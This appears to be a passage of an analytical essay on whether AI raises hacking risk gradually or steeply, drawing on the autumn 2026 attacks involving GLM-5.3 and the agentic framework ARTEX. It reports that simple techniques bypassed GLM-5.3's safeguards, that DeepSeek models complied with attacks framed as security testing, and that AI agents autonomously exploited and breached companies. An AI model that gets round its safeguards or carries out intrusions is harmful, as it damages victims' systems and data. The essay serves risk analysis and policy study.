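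The agents in RAND's retest needed no such guidance, and models have also broken into AISI's test ranges without human help. Hacking suits agents because a computer usually shows quickly whether a command worked, so the agent can find and correct many of its mistakes. On a real network, an expert may still be better at avoiding mistakes that alert a defender.

For laboratory work, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 conversations and coped better with badly written questions. The second improvement matters for narrowing the gap because writing good questions is a skill. But an experiment's failure can take days to show up and often doesn't reveal which step went wrong, so an agent has far fewer chances to correct itself.

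Agents also still make poor decisions about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. These were open research problems, which are harder than following an established procedure. The criteria were also based on one laboratory's decisions, which may not always have been the only sensible ones.

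The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had knowledge they had failed to use. A trained biologist is much more likely than a novice to know which hint to give, so skilled people still get more out of AI for that kind of work. This will probably remain true until agents no longer need such hints.

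## What the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 show

At the end of August 2026, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview became available for anyone to download. Within two months, reports of AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply in several countries. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of whether the risk from AI-assisted hacking rises gradually. The results are hard to interpret because new attack tools spread in the same weeks as the model, and almost all published figures measure something other than the number of attackers.

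### The order of events

Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company withheld them because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, dates the release of the weights to 28 August.

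By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, scoring 105 against 29 in two-hour runs of ExploitGym. It was only modestly better at finding them, scoring 84.5 against 77.2 on the CyberGym test. Its safeguards were also weak. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. If many would-be attackers had fallen just short of succeeding with GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 should have enabled many of them to succeed.

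On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, British officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

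These statements are compatible, since attacks can rise a lot and still lag behind the discovery of flaws. But the NCSC dated the start of the rise only in hindsight, and "marked" could mean 30% or 300%.

Part of the increase began before the weights came out, so their release can't have caused that part. Japan's monthly count of breaches was already climbing in July. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

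### What the numbers count

| Measurement | Earlier | Later | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach reports in Japan, per day | 10 in September | 52 in early October | Reports by organisations |
| Zero-day exploits, per month | 8 on average in 2025 | 22 in August 2026 | Exploits of flaws |
| New ARTEX consoles, per week | Under 10 in August | 900–1,300 after 8 October | Internet addresses |
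| Breaches at Japanese service providers, per month | Under 10 until summer | 52 in November | Breaches at providers |

The Japanese reports are the best official data. Companies must tell Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission about a breach within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) puts reports of unauthorised access at fewer than 200 a month from April to June and at 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total for September was 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That was about three times the monthly average for the previous financial year, and the daily rate then rose about fivefold in the first 16 days of October.

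The largest breaches also became more common. Four of the 830 exposed data on more than ten million people each, up from two in the previous six months. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, and they depend on when a company discovered a breach, which may be long after the break-in.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed, rose from 8 a month to 22. That rise is too big to be chance. The figures come from a September analysis by Google, which also found that disclosures and exploits of flaws had nearly doubled between January and August. But one skilled group can use several zero-day flaws, and thousands of people can use the same one, so we can't infer the number of attackers from these counts.

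ARTEX is a free program that directs an AI model of the user's choice through a break-in, with little human input after the first instruction. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July and said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but other people already had copies. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), Cox spoke to several who were still handing them out.

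Each user runs ARTEX from a web page called a console. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that researchers found 8,427 consoles open to the internet between June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program, and about 4,200 were online in the last week.

The researchers counted internet addresses. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and a user who changed addresses that often would be counted about six times between the withdrawal and late November. The count also includes many consoles that belong to researchers and professional security testers, but it misses every console behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would keep one. The count is therefore a poor guide to both the number of users and their skill.

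### Who the attackers were

The positions differ most over whether the attacks came from new, less skilled attackers or from existing attackers doing more. Several investigators' descriptions of ARTEX suggest new attackers. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that hackers had in effect outsourced the capability and "now you only need the intent to be successful".

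Those are judgements about what ARTEX makes possible. Most of the users whom investigators have described in any detail seem to have been hacking already:

- Microsoft attributed an attack on the software company ConnectWise to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, name the group as Storm-0940 and say it also tried to use ARTEX to reach other software companies.
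- Amazon found several groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The stolen keys then paid for the search for more keys.
- Google found a server on which AI agents studied newly released patches, wrote attacks on the flaws that the patches fixed, and launched them without human help. The operator wrote notes in Russian and kept a program for removing other hackers' back doors, which suggests some experience.

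The attackers in these cases were not beginners, and Google describes the users of such tools in general as criminals out for money and suspected Chinese spies. But investigators find it much easier to recognise groups they already track than newcomers with no known habits or infrastructure, so a thousand amateurs who each broke into one small company might never appear in a threat report.

The case that best fits Meyers' description is that of a hacker who directed AI agents at more than 1,200 websites on 25 September and left them to work. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, for about $5,000 in model use (Forlini (2026), *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, drawing on reporting by Reuters). Forlini doesn't say how skilled the hacker was. Whatever the hacker's skill, nine people with the same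 success could have caused as many breaches as Japan recorded in the first half of October.

The NCSC's account also suggests that AI is helping existing attackers more than creating new ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency credits the tools with "an uplift in capability" because they are fast, thorough, cheap and quick to learn from failure. But the agency also says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If the attacks were that easy, many people could already have carried them out by hand but probably lacked the time. An AI agent that supplies the labour lets these people attack more often without changing the number of people able to attack.

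Some of these attackers also chose new targets. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the rise in attacks on Japan to foreign hackers who used to be deterred by the language. Murray and colleagues would call this uplift in targets. It might also explain why Japan's figures rose so steeply, which is a reason not to assume that the rest of the world saw the same increase.

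Between creating new attackers and making existing ones busier, AI may also let existing attackers commit larger crimes than they could before. Amazon reported that ARTEX lets smaller groups run several campaigns at once on a scale they could not manage before. These groups could already break into one poorly defended company, but had only just become able to break into dozens at a time. Whether AI enabled anyone therefore depends on which harm one counts. In this case, it enabled the people who were already closest to being able to commit the larger crime, as the argument for a gradual rise predicts.

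Better evidence may come from the attackers' records. Investigators sometimes recover the instructions a hacker gave to an AI, which show fairly clearly whether the person knew what to ask for. OALABS Research recovered such instructions from the unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies earlier in the year, and McCarthy and Ramati have the leaked logs of an ARTEX user. A few hundred such records, sorted by how much each person seemed to know, would show more about who became able to carry out attacks than any count of consoles.

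### How reports can outrun attackers

The number of breach reports is the product of four factors:

$$\text{reports} = n \times k \times v \times q.$$

Here $n$ is the number of active attackers, $k$ is the number of successful break-ins per attacker, $v$ is the number of organisations each break-in affects, and $q$ is the share of those organisations that notice and report it. If each factor rose by half, reports would rise about fivefold, roughly as they did in Japan. Reports could also rise fivefold with no new attackers if the other three factors rose more.

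The number of victims per break-in matters. On 13 November, hackers broke into KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed its own report, this one attack would have produced more reports than the 2,094 that the Commission received between April and mid-October. The ConnectWise attack gave the hackers access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers.

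Jiji Press takes its figures from a survey by MM Research Institute, which found 237 breaches in Japan in all of November. That is far below the Commission's 830 for half of October. It seems unlikely that attacks fell that much, so the two bodies are probably counting different things.

Companies may also have detected a larger share of breaches. The NCSC describes the AI tools as noisy and therefore easy to notice, and companies that read about a wave of attacks are more likely to check their own systems and find old break-ins. But better detection could explain the whole rise in Japan only if companies went from noticing and reporting at most a fifth of their breaches to nearly all of them. A change that large within weeks is hard to believe, though a smaller one is likely.

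Each attacker became more productive partly because tools like ARTEX spread and access to models became cheaper at about the same time. Some of that access came through what the NCSC calls "illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. That part of the increase in productivity doesn't depend on open weights.

The third was the large number of newly disclosed flaws. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many organisations install patches late. Defenders found many of these flaws with AI, and Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400. So attacks may have risen partly because defenders were using AI to find flaws.

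Faster patching has the opposite effect, since it leaves attackers fewer open flaws. The autumn would presumably have been worse without it, so the figures may understate how much AI helps attackers who face unprepared defenders. Faster patching could also cause a temporary surge if attackers rush to use flaws they had been saving before defenders can fix them.

Allowing for all this, the number of successful attacks almost certainly rose, because so many unrelated sources report an increase. McCarthy and Ramati's claim of "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" deserves some skepticism, because they work for Wiz, a company that sells protection against them. How much of the increase came from new attackers is unknown.

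### Weeks are not capability increments

Even if the number of attackers did jump in October, that wouldn't prove that the aggregate curve is steep, because its horizontal axis is AI capability, not time.

Suppose 1,000 people could all break into companies with a new tool. One of them hears about it in the first week, and the number who have heard doubles every week. By the tenth week, 512 are using it, though neither the tool nor the model behind it has changed. All 1,000 may have become able to do this at once, when the tool came out, which would be a steep rise in risk. Or they may have become able a few at a time over the previous five models and only now started trying, which would be a gradual rise. The weekly counts would be the same in both cases.

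The spread of ARTEX looks a lot like Granovetter's riot, in that each person who joined may have made it easier for others to follow. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to around a thousand after the takedown. No model became a hundred times better in that time, and publicity probably caused much of the increase. An English translation appeared on the day the developer withdrew the original, and by late November people had copied it more than 6,900 times on GitHub.

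The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to the cheap Flash models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They preferred these models for their balance of ability and cost, and because the models did not refuse work described as security testing. The hacker who broke into about 100 companies also used DeepSeek, together with Anthropic's Claude Code.

GLM-5.3 was therefore not the main model used in the attacks for which there is evidence, even though it was the strongest open-weight model for hacking and ARTEX works with it. This may be because it needs hardware that Cornelißen calls a brutal hurdle, and because easy targets don't require the best model. Its release was a weaker test than it first appears, because many attackers never used its extra capability. They may do so later, once the model is cheaper to run or ARTEX's usual targets have improved their defences.

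ARTEX contains no model of its own, but it lets an existing model do more of the work of an attack. This can sharply increase the number of people able to carry one out, without any change in the model. On a curve that measures capability only by model release, that increase would be missing or would appear to come from whichever model came out that month.

Tests at release therefore can't settle how dangerous an open-weight model is. DeepSeek could not have tested its models with every tool that other people would later write for them, and a developer that has published its weights can't respond when someone builds a better tool.

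### What the episode does to each position

The autumn's attacks fit the argument for a gradual rise fairly well, at least for common kinds of hacking. Hacking did not immediately go from rare to universal after an unusually capable open-weight model was released. The increase began before the release and took months to build up, and the attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. In that respect, Lambert's "acceleration" was a good description. Minor harms also came before major ones, which is consistent with the more optimistic version of the argument.

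However, the episode gives little support to the idea that risk rises gradually because attackers differ in skill. The same pattern would have appeared if equally skilled attackers had all been given tireless assistants.

The attacks are also evidence against the hope that a gradual rise in risk leaves time to react. On 22 September, 25 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was no visible rise in attacks to match the surge in patches. Twenty-four days later, Japan had received 830 breach reports in half a month. A government that had waited three weeks after the release to check for harm before allowing the next one would have seen very little.

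ARTEX gives some support to the case for a steep rise, because it shows that one free program can give thousands of people the same ability within weeks. The steep view would have strong evidence if most of the people behind those consoles were newcomers who could not have hacked anything in July. Nobody has shown this so far, and the named cases tend to suggest the opposite.

The autumn attacks also provide little evidence about difficult attacks. Good security practice would have stopped nearly everything the NCSC saw, so the attackers mostly succeeded against easy targets that many people could already break into. A steep rise in risk is most plausible where few people can succeed today, such as against well-defended networks. The later results from AISI's hardened test range are more relevant to such targets, but they involve closed models that were not used in most of these attacks.

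The attacks gave the most support to the third position, that counting capable attackers is the wrong measure. One person with $5,000 reached about 100 companies, and one break-in at a service provider reached about 2,200. Harm can therefore multiply while the number of attackers stays the same. The FBI does not expect such attacks to end soon. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

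But the number of attackers could become important again. If each attacker can now do so much more, a wave of newcomers with such tools would do much more harm than a wave of the same size would have done a year earlier.
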